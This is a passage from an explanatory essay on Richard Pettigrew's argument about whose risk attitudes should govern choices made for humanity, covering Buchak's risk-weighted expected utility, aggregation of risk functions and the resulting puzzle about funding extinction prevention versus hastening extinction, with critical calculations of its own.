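# Richard Pettigrew on whose risk attitudes should govern choices made on behalf of humanity

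## What does it mean to choose for others under risk?

People differ in how they respond to risk. Some prefer a safe result to a gamble with a slightly better average, others prefer the gamble, and many philosophers think neither group is making a mistake. When the stakes are their own, each can follow their own inclination. The choice is harder when a donor or a government department makes it and other people live with the result. Should the chooser use their own attitude to risk, the attitudes of the people affected, or some neutral attitude that morality prescribes for everybody?

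Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argues that someone choosing for others should use an *aggregate risk attitude*, which combines the risk attitudes of the people affected and gives extra weight to those of the more risk-averse. A *risk attitude* is how much weight a person gives to worse outcomes relative to better ones, beyond their probabilities. Pettigrew applies this view to whether to spend money on preventing human extinction. A long future might be wonderful, but it might also be miserable on a vast scale. Most people are risk-averse, so the aggregate probably is too, which means it gives extra weight to the possible misery. A chooser who adopts it and wants the greatest sum of well-being may have to prefer hastening extinction to preventing it.

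Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), he says that the conclusion must be wrong but that he "can't pinpoint where the argument itself goes astray". He means the argument as a challenge to *longtermism*, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future and improving the lives in it. In an online discussion of the paper, he described it as an attempt to grapple with a tension between his philanthropic commitments and his views about risk.

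The argument grew out of Lara Buchak's work. Her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a decision theory that allows different risk attitudes. In 2017 she proposed a rule for choosing on another person's behalf, and in a 2019 lecture she applied her theory to long-term priorities, with results rather unlike Pettigrew's. Pettigrew (2022) reports in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that she concluded morality requires spending a fixed sum on averting extinction rather than on the health of people alive now, but on their health rather than on improving the chance of a wonderful far future.

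That working paper, dated January 2022, is the earliest of three versions of Pettigrew's argument. Pettigrew (2022) revised it that August as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, and the philosophy journal *The Monist* published the third version under the same title in 2024. Between the first and third versions, Mogensen (2022) criticized the argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, and Pettigrew (2023) replied in *Utilitarianism and risk* in June 2023.

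### What utilitarianism leaves open

*Total utilitarianism* is the view that an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being. A total utilitarian who knew exactly what each action would lead to would need no further theory. In practice, an action has a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and a ranking of outcomes does not by itself yield a ranking of actions. Pettigrew says in the *Monist* article that the theory of value supplies the ends of moral action and decision theory supplies the means.

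Utilitarians usually choose between risky actions by comparing their *expected utility*. They multiply the utility of each possible outcome (for a total utilitarian, the well-being it contains) by its probability, add up the products for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. The most common argument for longtermism uses this rule. In the January version, Pettigrew imagines a donation to malaria nets with a 90% chance of giving ten children another 70 years of life each, which comes to 630 expected life years. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction by only one in a million billion comes to about 9,000, because the future it protects could hold billions of billions of life years.

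But the claim that more well-being is better does not imply that we should maximize expected well-being. Pettigrew's reply to Mogensen first makes the point with probabilities. Suppose two people have the same evidence but different, equally reasonable prior beliefs, so one thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of rising and the other thinks 25%. A gamble that yields 5 units of well-being if the index rises and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 2.5 on the first person's probability and 1.25 on the second's, so they disagree about whether it beats a guaranteed 2 units. Utilitarianism does not specify whose probability to use, and Pettigrew thinks it does not specify whose risk attitude to use either.

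A longtermist can reply that maximising expected utility is the only rational way to choose. That may be true, but it is a claim about rationality that doesn't follow from the theory of value, so it needs its own defence.

### Forty-nine lives or a hundred

The *Monist* article tests the thesis on a donor called Sheila, a total utilitarian with two options. If she picks the first, 49 extra people are certain to live happy lives after her death. If she picks the second, there is a 50% chance of 100 extra happy people and a 50% chance of none. If each happy life counts as one unit of utility, the sure option has an expected utility of 49 and the gamble has 50, so according to expected utility theory, Sheila should gamble. Yet Pettigrew thinks it seems quite rational for her to refuse, because the sure option is guaranteed to do a lot of good and the gamble has a 50% chance of doing none.

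A familiar explanation for refusals like this, consistent with expected utility theory, is that later units of a good are worth less than earlier ones. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak distinguishes this explanation from another using two people who both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be certain of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by diminishing value, which is wrong in Bob's case.

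Sheila is in Bob's position and cannot escape it, because a total utilitarian must hold that the hundredth happy life adds as much good as the first. If she may refuse the gamble, it must be for some reason other than the value of the outcomes.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

Buchak's theory represents attitudes to risk through the weights given to outcomes. Under her rule for valuing options, *risk-weighted expected utility*, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that this rule is formally identical to an earlier one that John Quiggin published in 1982. Quiggin meant his rule as a description of how people choose, while Buchak means hers as an account of how they may rationally choose.

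A *risk function*, R, represents a person's risk attitude. It turns probabilities into weights, with R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, and it rises continuously in between. Suppose an option has three possible outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Its risk-weighted expected utility is

[R(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − R(p₂ + p₃)] × u₁ + [R(p₂ + p₃) − R(p₃)] × u₂ + R(p₃) × u₃

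Each bracket is R applied to the chance of doing at least as well as the outcome in question, minus R applied to the chance of doing strictly better. If R(x) = x, the brackets equal p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the formula is ordinary expected utility. If instead R(x) = x² and the three outcomes are equally likely, the worst outcome gets a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9. Expected utility would give each a weight of 1/3, so this R makes the worst outcome count for far more without changing any probability or utility.

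Functions of the form R(x) = x^k are convenient because one number, k, describes the whole attitude to risk. The attitude is risk-averse if k is above 1, risk-neutral if k equals 1, and risk-inclined if k is below 1. In Sheila's gamble, the worst outcome adds nothing and the best adds 100 lives with weight R(1/2), so the gamble is worth 100 × R(1/2). The sure option is worth 49, since the weights always sum to 1. Any well-being the universe contains anyway is added to both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The sure option is therefore worth more whenever R(1/2) is below 0.49, which for R(x) = x^k means k above about 1.03.

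That is a very slight aversion to risk, and it is enough only because Pettigrew made the two options so close in value. The gamble is worth about 33 guaranteed lives at k = 1.6, which he calls moderate, and 25 at k = 2.

The best-known evidence on whether these risk attitudes are rational, rather than just common, comes from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums makes both preferences maximise expected utility, because the two require contradictory inequalities. Buchak's rule allows both. If R(x) = x² and the three sums have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the preferred option scores higher in each pair, by 0.02 to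 0.0121 in the first and 1 to 0.9901 in the second. When a commenter suggested that Sheila's case was really one of diminishing value, Pettigrew replied that the Allais preferences show diminishing value cannot explain all risk aversion.

The evidence is limited because, as he granted in the same discussion, other theories also fit the Allais choices, including one that counts the regret of passing up a sure thing. A defender of expected utility can also say that most people are irrational in these cases. Buchak replies that taking means to an end involves more than judging how good and how likely each outcome is. Two people can agree on both and still have to decide whether to make sure of something decent or try for something excellent. Expected utility theory assumes that every rational person must settle that trade-off by the average. Much of the rest of Pettigrew's argument depends on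 whether that assumption is true.

### The birdwatcher's two trips

One objection to letting people weight outcomes by rank is that they may make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another series would have. Pettigrew discusses this objection in the January version but in neither of the later ones. His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. On Monday she must choose between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has. On Tuesday she must choose, for another trip, between seeing 49 different species for sure and seeing 100 if the migration *has* started but none if it has not. She thinks the migration is as likely to have started as not. Being risk-averse, she chooses the safe option both times and sees 98 species. If she had taken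 both risky trips, she would have seen exactly 100, whether or not the migration had started.

Pettigrew's reply depends on whether she expected the second choice. If she did, she can work out on Monday what she will do on Tuesday. If she has already chosen the safe trip, the risky Tuesday trip would leave her with either 149 species or 49, so she will choose the safe one and a certain 98. If she has already chosen the risky trip, the other risky trip guarantees 100, while the safe one would leave her with 149 or 49, so she will take the guarantee. Monday's choice is therefore between 98 and 100, and she takes the risky trip on Monday and the other risky trip on Tuesday.

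Suppose instead that Tuesday's choice surprises her. She does end up with 98, but Pettigrew denies that this counts against the theory, because the same can happen to expected utility maximisers. Someone who learns something between two bets, and changes their probabilities accordingly, can accept a pair of bets that is certain to lose money overall, and nobody thinks they were irrational to learn.

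The reply for the foreseen case seems right. The reply for the unforeseen case is weaker, because the bettor's beliefs changed for a good reason between the bets, whereas Sheila has the same beliefs and the same risk attitude on both days. Looking ahead also has a drawback. Over a long run of independent gambles, the total tends to come out near its average, so a risk-averse person who evaluates the whole run will choose more and more like an expected utility maximiser. That might matter a good deal to a foundation making hundreds of small grants, but it is much less relevant to the survival of humanity, which offers no long run to average over.

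### Own attitude or aggregate attitude

Even if Buchak is right about rational choice, her theory does not determine whose risk function to use in a moral decision. Pettigrew gives two arguments with different answers. In both, Buchak's is the correct decision theory, and the morally right choice is the one it recommends when the utilities measure moral goodness.

In Pettigrew's own-attitude argument, each person uses their own risk function. The idea, as he describes it in the August version, is that a person choosing morally replaces what they want with what is good but otherwise chooses as they would prudently, with the same attitude to risk. The conclusion therefore applies only to people who are risk-averse enough. By his numbers, they should give to an imaginary charity that hastens extinction, while a risk-neutral donor with the same evidence and values should keep funding extinction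 prevention.

According to the aggregate argument, everyone should choose using the combined risk attitude of the people the choice affects, weighted towards the risk-averse. This implies that a bold donor and a timid one should make the same choice, and that both should hasten extinction if the combined attitude is risk-averse enough.

Pettigrew calls the aggregate conclusion the stronger one, and it does apply to more people. But the aggregate argument replaces a premise of the own-attitude argument rather than building on that argument. A risk-neutral donor choosing for a risk-averse population cannot follow both. Showing that donors should not impose their own caution on humanity would not weaken the aggregate argument and, if anything, would support it. The aggregate argument depends instead on a moral principle about deferring to other people's risk attitudes, and on facts about what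 those attitudes are.

A commenter on the paper resisted the moral principle, asking why a utilitarian who disagrees with other people about risk should defer to them when she would not defer to them about what is good. Pettigrew answered that there may be a fact about what is good, and she may think she has it right, but that risk attitudes are "something more like subjective preferences". He allowed that a total utilitarian could consistently ignore everyone else's risk attitudes. He thought this was the wrong moral view, but said he was not clear how to settle the matter.

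Pettigrew's answer explains why the donor's own attitude to risk has no special authority over what happens to other people. It gives less support to the claim that those people's attitudes, suitably combined, should replace the donor's. One could just as well conclude that no one's attitude to risk should decide the matter, and choose the option with the best average outcome. To support the claim, Pettigrew needs cases in which a chooser seems to owe it to other people to defer to their caution.

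## Whose risk attitudes does Pettigrew say the chooser should use?

Both of Pettigrew's 2022 working papers rely on a case about eight hikers roped together on a snow-covered mountain. The next stretch is dangerous to climb and almost impossible to climb back down. If the leader falls there, she will drag everyone with her and injure them severely. The weather is changing, so she has to decide without consulting the others. All eight want the summit equally, mind injury equally and agree about the odds, but they have different risk attitudes. The leader knows from years of climbing with them that five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should lead them all down. He infers that when a choice might seriously harm people who differ about risk, the chooser should give more weight to the cautious ones.

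The *Monist* article uses a party instead of the mountain. You are organising an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic and can pay for better air filters or better catering, but not both. If you buy the filters, nobody catches anything, but the food is mediocre. Better catering makes the party better if no guest is infectious and much worse if any guest is. Suppose, for illustration, that the filters guarantee a party worth 6, while the catering gives a 70% chance of a party worth 10 and a 30% chance of one worth 0. You are risk-neutral, so you would prefer the catering, which has an expected utility of 7. But the catering is worth only 4.9 to a guest with R(x) = x². Since you know that most of the guests are about that cautious, Pettigrew thinks you should buy the filters.

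The two cases support different claims. The party case is evidence that an organiser should put the guests' attitudes before her own. It isn't evidence that a cautious minority deserves extra weight, because most of the guests are risk-averse and a simple vote would also favour the filters. Only the hikers' case is relevant to that claim, and Pettigrew left it out of the published article while keeping the claim.

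### Caution by default

Pettigrew credits Buchak with the first general rule for choices like these. Under her *Risk Principle*, published in 2017, you should choose for another person using their own risk attitude if you know it. If you don't, you should assume they have "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

Buchak distinguishes rational attitudes from reasonable ones. An attitude is rational if it is formally consistent, but it may still be unreasonable. Pettigrew compares such an attitude to not minding pain if it comes on a Tuesday, an example from Derek Parfit. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) imagines someone who would value a career in music ten times as much as one in law. If they had a 98% chance of succeeding in music, she thinks choosing law would be unreasonably cautious. She tentatively sets the limit at caring roughly five times as much about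 the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which rules out caring only about the worst outcome. For R(x) = x^k, the limit is a k of about 2.6, considerably more cautious than the 1.6 that Pettigrew calls moderate.

Buchak argues for defaulting to caution because, when we choose for someone else, we should do what nobody could fault us for. She contrasts risks with ice cream. If you are buying ice cream for an acquaintance and know that most people prefer chocolate, that is reason enough to buy chocolate, even if a sizeable minority prefer vanilla. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizeable minority would not, you may not take it on your acquaintance's behalf, because avoiding risk is the default and there is no default flavour.

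An obvious objection is that a bold person could equally fault us for being too cautious. Buchak replies with the example of a car pool. If you find that the back seatbelts are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all rather have gone without. She thinks the Risk Principle fits our considered practice here, but she admits, "I do not know why there is an asymmetry here". Actual practice is more mixed than her example suggests. Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a survey of the debate, cites a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, who found that people's choices for others have little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. Choosers become more cautious in some contexts and bolder in others.

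In a July conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among several people. She uses this connection to build a schema for principles about risk, both when you know a person's attitude and when you don't. The connection might also explain the default to caution. Thoma describes an earlier argument of Buchak's in which choosing for someone is a matter of fairness among that person's possible future selves, so concern for the worst-off self favours caution. Thoma objects that the same concern should favour caution even when we know the person is bold, but Buchak says we should defer to the person's attitude in that case.

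Others would make the default depend on the situation. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes take a risk for another person even when a safer option is better on average, most plausibly when all the options are bad. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, a Princeton thesis, agrees with Buchak that we should defer to people's risk attitudes when we know them. When we don't, Zhou would have us maximise expected utility in choices we make often, and avoid risk in rare choices that affect many people. Decisions about humanity's survival are rare and affect a great many people, so Zhou's view would imply that we should be cautious in making them, even without evidence that the people affected are cautious.

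Buchak applied the default to climate policy. She argues that we have no good evidence about the risk attitudes of future people and that they haven't authorised us to decide for them, so we must treat them as being as cautious as is reasonable. In her simplified example, an "industrious" policy carries a 5% chance of six degrees of warming and a "precautionary" policy a 1% chance. Future people get −10,000 if that warming happens. If it doesn't, they get 500 under the industrious policy and nothing under the precautionary one. The industrious policy has the higher expected utility for them, −25 against −100. But with k = 2.5, close to Buchak's limit, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248. People alive now have less to lose from warming and may well prefer the industrious policy. But there are at least as many future people, and they have more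 at stake, so Buchak thinks their preference should prevail. She generalises this as the *Future Risk-Avoidance Principle*: if the largest effects of a decision are on a large group of future people, we should make a very risk-averse choice. Mogensen denies that respect for other people's risk attitudes requires this.

### Where Pettigrew departs from Buchak

Pettigrew thinks the Risk Principle is partly right but handles evidence badly. Suppose you know that an acquaintance is risk-inclined. Because you don't know exactly how risk-inclined, the principle requires you to treat them as extremely cautious, even though you know they are not. One could patch this by using the most cautious attitude that the evidence leaves open. Pettigrew thinks that is still too strict, because the patched rule would forbid you to take a risk that your acquaintance is almost certain to accept, as long as the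 odds of a refusal were one in a million. Even if it turned out that they would have refused, he says, it would be strange for them to find fault with you. They would wish you had chosen differently, but they could see that you had relied on very strong evidence.

This objection has less force against Buchak's later statement of her view. In 2019 she left open whether "sufficient evidence" about someone's attitude could replace knowledge of it. If it could, odds of a million to one would presumably be sufficient. Buchak and Pettigrew still disagree about intermediate cases. Buchak keeps the default until the evidence justifies leaving it, whereas Pettigrew has no default and thinks each bit of evidence that a person is bold should make us choose a little more boldly for them.

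He also denies that the most cautious member of a group has a veto. He says a person can reasonably be so risk-averse that the dangers of nuclear power seem to outweigh its benefits. But a policymaker may still build nuclear power stations if the vast majority disagree, even after giving cautious people's views extra weight. Three hikers in eight are enough to make the group turn back, while a small minority of citizens is not enough to stop a power station. Pettigrew doesn't say where the threshold lies between the two.

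His last restriction is that the principle covers only choices that might harm someone. Suppose you are picking a holiday for yourself and a companion. You know Budapest will be very good, while Bucharest might be either just good or wonderful. Pettigrew thinks you may choose Bucharest even if your companion is risk-averse, since the worst that can happen is a good holiday. This harm restriction seems to exclude Sheila's choice about extra happy lives, where the worst outcome is that no extra people exist. It does not exclude choices about human survival, because a long future might be miserable.

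### Averaging risk functions

The *revised Risk Principle* that results appears in full only in the working papers. It applies wherever a choice might harm the people it affects, and it has three clauses:

- If you are choosing for one person and are unsure of their risk attitude, combine the attitudes they might have. Give each one weight according to how likely it is, but give the cautious ones more than their likelihood warrants.
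- If you are choosing for a group whose members have different attitudes, combine those attitudes and give the more cautious members extra weight.
- If you don't know what attitudes a group has, or which group your choice will affect, work out a combined attitude for each possible group. Then combine the results according to how likely each group is, again with extra weight for the cautious ones.

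The last clause applies to a donor deciding about the future of humanity, and it gives caution extra weight twice, once within each possible population and once between them.

To illustrate how the combining might work, Pettigrew suggests a weighted average. If the members of a group have risk functions R₁ to Rₙ, the group's risk function is

R_G = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₙRₙ

The weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1, and a more risk-averse person gets a larger weight. Pettigrew offers this only as an example. He does not settle which rule should combine people's risk attitudes or how much extra weight more risk-averse people should get.

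Applying the formula to the hikers casts doubt on whether the example supports giving cautious people extra weight at all. Suppose the summit is worth 1, injury 0 and turning back 0.72, and the group has an 80% chance of reaching the top. Five risk-neutral hikers value going on at 0.8. Three cautious hikers with k = 2 value it at 0.64 and want to turn back. The equal-weight average is 0.74, which is above 0.72, so the leader should go on. She should turn back only if each cautious hiker counts for more than about 1.7 times as much as each risk-neutral one. But if the three have k = 2.5, which is still within Buchak's limit, they value going on at about 0.57. The equal-weight average is then just under 0.715, so the leader should turn back even without extra weights. An average already reflects how strongly people dislike a risk as well as how many of them dislike it. So Pettigrew's verdict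 on the hikers is a reason not to decide by majority vote, but someone who weights everybody equally can often accept it.

When everyone faces the same outcomes, averaging their risk functions preserves any preference they all share, but averaging their exponents may not. Suppose two people, one with k = 1 and the other with k = 3, will share the result of a gamble. Gamble A gives a 70% chance of 29 units, a 20% chance of 229 and a 10% chance of nothing. Gamble B gives a 60% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. Both people prefer A, which is worth 66.1 to B's 60 at k = 1, and 22.7 to B's 21.6 at k = 3. But a compromise attitude of k = 2 favours B, by 36 to 31.5. Pettigrew's formula avoids this because valuing a gamble with the averaged function gives the same result as averaging the two people's own valuations. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, proves something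 similar for people who judge a gamble by a single point in its range of outcomes, such as the median. If a group uses a compromise point that none of its members uses, it can go against a judgement they all share, which can't happen if it averages their own valuations. The hikers all face the same outcomes, but the people affected by most public decisions do not, so the guarantee for Pettigrew's formula doesn't cover those decisions.

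*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a study of how organisations reach decisions, shows that requiring everyone's approval, which gives each member a veto, makes a group more risk-averse, while letting any single member approve makes it more risk-seeking. So even if we knew everyone's risk attitude exactly, the group could be cautious or bold depending on the rule, and the cases of the hikers and the party are too simple to show which rule is right.

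### Consent as a rival explanation

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should defer to other people's risk attitudes. They see little reason to adopt someone else's risk attitude if it is only an idiosyncratic judgement about how to pursue their goals, and not part of what is good for them. They make an exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. That exception might cover a government department, but it wouldn't cover a private donor like the one in Pettigrew's argument. If risk attitudes do express what is in people's interests, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that deferring to them conflicts with other plausible principles.

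Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object to giving cautious attitudes extra weight, which they call "a seemingly unprincipled asymmetry". A chooser who wanted to respect other people's attitudes could be more even-handed, by averaging the reasonable attitudes or by ranking one option above another only when every reasonable attitude does. The only reason they can find for favouring the cautious is that it fits our intuitions about cases like the hikers. They think the intuition that the leader should turn back is explained more naturally by a duty to avoid significant risks of harm to which the others haven't consented, though they don't claim that there is such a duty. It would also explain the party case, and it fits Buchak's seatbelt example especially well, since that example was already about permission.

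They give two cases in which the explanations lead to different verdicts. In the first, a patient has agreed to a risky operation that is beneficial on average, but the surgeon doesn't know the patient's risk attitude. Most people would let the surgeon operate, and the patient's consent explains why. Pettigrew's view, however, seems to forbid the operation because the patient may well be risk-averse. In the second case, you give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, which seems fine even if you have no idea how they feel about risk.

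The harm restriction deals with the raffle ticket, since nobody is harmed by losing a raffle. It doesn't help with the operation, which might do serious harm. Pettigrew could answer that agreeing to an operation is evidence of being willing to take the risk, and his principle lets evidence count. This seems right for a patient who has weighed the risks. It works less well for a patient who signs the form because they trust the surgeon, since they have given permission but their signature is little evidence of their attitude to risk.

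The consent view also has difficulties. Suppose the leader knows that all eight hikers are eager to go on but still can't ask them. If only actual consent will do, she must turn back, which seems too strict. If it is enough that they would consent, she has to consider their risk attitudes after all. A defender of the consent view also has to explain why the government may build a nuclear power station when some people who live nearby never agreed to the danger. The defender might say that the risk to each of them is too small to be significant. Pettigrew's weighting handles this case more easily.

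Even so, the rival explanation damages his argument. A duty not to impose serious risks without consent limits what a chooser may do to people, but it doesn't provide a risk function for ranking every option. Pettigrew needs one to compare his two charities.

### Means, ends and deference

Whether we should defer to a risk attitude may depend on what kind of attitude it is. Thoma asks us to imagine a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18, an average loss of 1.8 years. The patient would have accepted the certain loss, but someone else chooses the gamble for them, and they lose nothing. If the patient valued safety for its own sake, the choice still failed them, because it exposed them to a danger they cared about avoiding. But if their caution was only a way of pursuing more years of life, they got everything they wanted, even though they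 would have chosen differently.

Buchak's theory treats risk attitudes as part of how people pursue their ends, not as ends themselves. Thoma concludes that if Buchak is right, the usual consequentialist reasons for deference don't apply to risk attitudes. Those reasons are that a person's values determine what is good for them, or are our best evidence of it, and both reasons concern ends. There might be other reasons to defer, such as respect for autonomy, but Thoma doubts these too, since a cautious person might be happy for someone bolder to act on their behalf.

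This is awkward for Pettigrew because he addresses his argument to total utilitarians. To argue that they may be risk-averse, he has to treat a risk attitude as a view about means. But if that is all a risk attitude is, a utilitarian has little reason to adopt anyone else's. Pettigrew could appeal to autonomy instead, but a longtermist who accepted that appeal could use it to object to a charity that works to end humanity without humanity's agreement.

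## Is the aggregate risk-averse enough to change extinction-risk priorities?

Pettigrew's argument requires an aggregate risk attitude cautious enough to reverse the ranking of his two imaginary charities. The *Happy Future Fund* lowers the probability of extinction. The *Quiet End Foundation* raises it, by working towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. A donor can give to either or do nothing. Pettigrew chose the values and probabilities below for the August 2022 version and kept them in the *Monist* article. The last column gives the rounded effect of a donation to the Fund.

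| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from a donation to the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | +10⁻¹⁰ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | the remainder, about 0.99 | +10⁻⁵ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | −10⁻⁵ |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | +10⁻¹² |

One unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. In both long futures, ten billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁹ life years. Pettigrew assumes that the worst misery is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. The middling future covers everything from a long, mediocre future to a shorter, happier one. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one because he grants longtermists that the long rise in human well-being will probably continue.

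Each charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand" here by mistake; his formulas use the smaller figure.) The other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion to their starting size.

On these numbers, donating to the Fund adds about a billion units of expected utility, and donating to the Foundation subtracts about a billion. But Pettigrew finds that the order reverses if the donor's risk function is R(x) = x^k with k of 1.5 or more, so that the Foundation ranks first, then doing nothing, then the Fund.

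### Why a little caution is enough

It may seem odd that such moderate caution can outweigh a billion units. Pettigrew reports this result without breaking it down, so the calculations below use his numbers but are not his.

Nearly all of the Fund's expected benefit comes from the extra one in ten billion chance of the long happy future. The Fund adds only a hundredth as much probability to the long miserable future, so for an expected utility maximiser the gain is 100 times the loss. Under the risk-weighted rule, a small change in probability counts in proportion to the slope of R at that point. For the worst outcome, this is the slope just below 1, which is about k. For the best outcome, it is the slope at one in 100,000, which is much flatter if k is above 1. The first slope is 100,000^(k − 1) times the second. At k = 1.5, a small increase in the probability of the worst outcome therefore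 counts about 316 times as much as an equal increase for the best. The Fund adds only 100 times as much probability to the best outcome, so under this rule the added risk of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness.

The verdict flips at a k of about 1.41. Someone with that attitude would be indifferent between 38 happy lives for sure and a 50% chance of 100. Buchak's limit of reasonable caution is much higher, at a k of about 2.6. So if Pettigrew's numbers are right and the aggregate has the form x^k, his argument doesn't require people to be especially risk-averse.

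The January 2022 version was even less favorable to the Fund. Pettigrew argued that trying to secure a happy future might make a miserable one more likely. Research into AI safety or nuclear safety, for example, involves imagining the most devastating uses of a technology, and could show bad actors how to carry them out. In that version, the Fund added only three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. With those numbers, it ranks below doing nothing at a k of only about 1.08.

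### How far the result depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tests his result with other probabilities of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's one in six, and with much larger and much smaller effects of the donation. The Foundation is still the better choice whenever k is at least 1.5. Counting animals, or future artificial intelligences and simulated minds, doesn't make the Fund the better choice either, because it adds to the possible misery as well as to the possible happiness.

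He finds the result more sensitive to two other assumptions, one of which is the value of the happy future. If art, science and philosophy are good in themselves, beyond the pleasure people take in them, they add to the happy future, and there may be nothing comparable to subtract from the miserable one. At k = 1.5, the Foundation stays ahead only if these goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6, the limit is about 8.5. Pettigrew rejects the further view that the existence of intelligent beings is good however they live, a view that would make even the miserable future less bad. He thinks we value human existence for what people might do with it, and in the miserable future they never do those things.

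Pettigrew also supposes that both charities spend some of the money on improving the future if there is one, which makes the happy future 2n times as likely, and the middling one n times as likely, relative to the miserable one. As n rises, the Fund overtakes the Foundation almost at once if k = 1.5, only when n is nearly 5 if k = 1.7, and not even at n = 9 if k = 2. Pettigrew infers that a donor with k = 2 would need a very dramatic shift towards improving the future. But n = 11 would be enough at any k up to Buchak's limit, because the miserable future would then be so unlikely that the Fund's benefit to the middling future outweighs it.

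Pettigrew doesn't vary the value of the middling future on its own. This future is by far the most likely, and he values it at only 10¹¹. If it lasted a billion years with ten billion people alive at a time, the average year of life in it would be worth a hundred-millionth of a year in the happy future. Suppose instead that ten billion people live for a thousand years at a fifth of the happy level. The middling future is then worth 2 × 10¹², and the Fund is the better choice at every k up to Buchak's limit. The Fund adds about ten million times as much probability to the middling future as to the miserable one, so the middling future doesn't have to be very good for the Fund to be the better choice.

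The absolute chance of a happy future matters as well as its ratio to the chance of a miserable one. If we ignore the middling future, the verdict flips where the chance of a happy future, raised to the power k, equals the chance of a miserable one. With Pettigrew's chances of one in 100,000 and one in ten million, that happens at k = 1.4. If the chances were instead one in ten and one in a thousand, the ratio would still be 100 to 1, but the verdict would flip at a k of about 3, beyond Buchak's limit. A longtermist who thinks a wonderful future is fairly likely can therefore accept considerable risk aversion and still fund extinction prevention.

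### How people weigh small chances

Even on Pettigrew's own numbers, the claim that most people are risk-averse doesn't show that the aggregate has the shape he needs. He cites three studies for that claim. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979), in *Utility Theory*, and Oliver (2003), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Test of the Allais Paradox Using Health Outcomes*, gave people choices like Allais's, though Oliver used health instead of money. Both found that many people chose in ways that expected utility theory rules out. Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, argue that the diminishing value of money cannot explain why people turn down small bets with favourable odds. They attribute these refusals to a dislike of losses and a habit of judging each bet on its own.

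These are good reasons to doubt that people maximise expected utility. But they give us little evidence about how people weigh a one in 100,000 chance of something wonderful, and the comparison of the charities depends on that weight. Under Buchak's rule, the two usual Allais preferences together imply that the step from 99% to certainty counts for more than the step from 10% to 11%, but they don't determine how much steps near 0% count.

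Experiments that measure how people weight probabilities across the whole range usually find that they give small chances of a gain too much weight, which is the opposite of what Pettigrew needs. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) found this in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), who measured the risk preferences of nearly 3,000 people in 30 countries for *All Over the Map*, found the same general pattern: people sought risk when the chance of a gain was small and avoided it when the chance was large. The popularity of lottery tickets also fits this pattern.

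Such a person can be risk-averse in Sheila's choice and still support the Fund. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, a 50% chance of 100 happy lives is worth about as much as 42 for certain. But a one in 100,000 chance of the best outcome gets a weight of about one in 1,100. If the same curve applies to the whole range of outcomes, the one in ten million chance of the worst gets about one in 11,000. Both extremes get weights far above their probabilities, but the happy future gets about ten times the weight of the miserable one, which is enough to favor the Fund.

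That calculation extrapolates the curve far beyond the data, since neither study used chances anywhere near one in 100,000. Pettigrew could also say that people who overweight tiny chances are misjudging them, and that a chooser shouldn't defer to a mistake. He may be right, but Buchak's theory allows risk functions of this shape, and the studies he cites also record how people happen to choose. He would need a reason to treat the Allais preferences as attitudes that deserve respect and the lottery player's as errors.

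### Averaging the bold and the cautious

Even if everybody has a risk function of the form x^k, whether the aggregate favours the Foundation depends on how we combine their risk functions, as another calculation from Pettigrew's numbers shows. Suppose half the people are risk-neutral (k = 1) and the other half have k = 2. Averaging the exponents gives k = 1.5 and the Foundation wins, but if we average the risk functions, as Pettigrew suggests, the Fund wins by about 490 million units.

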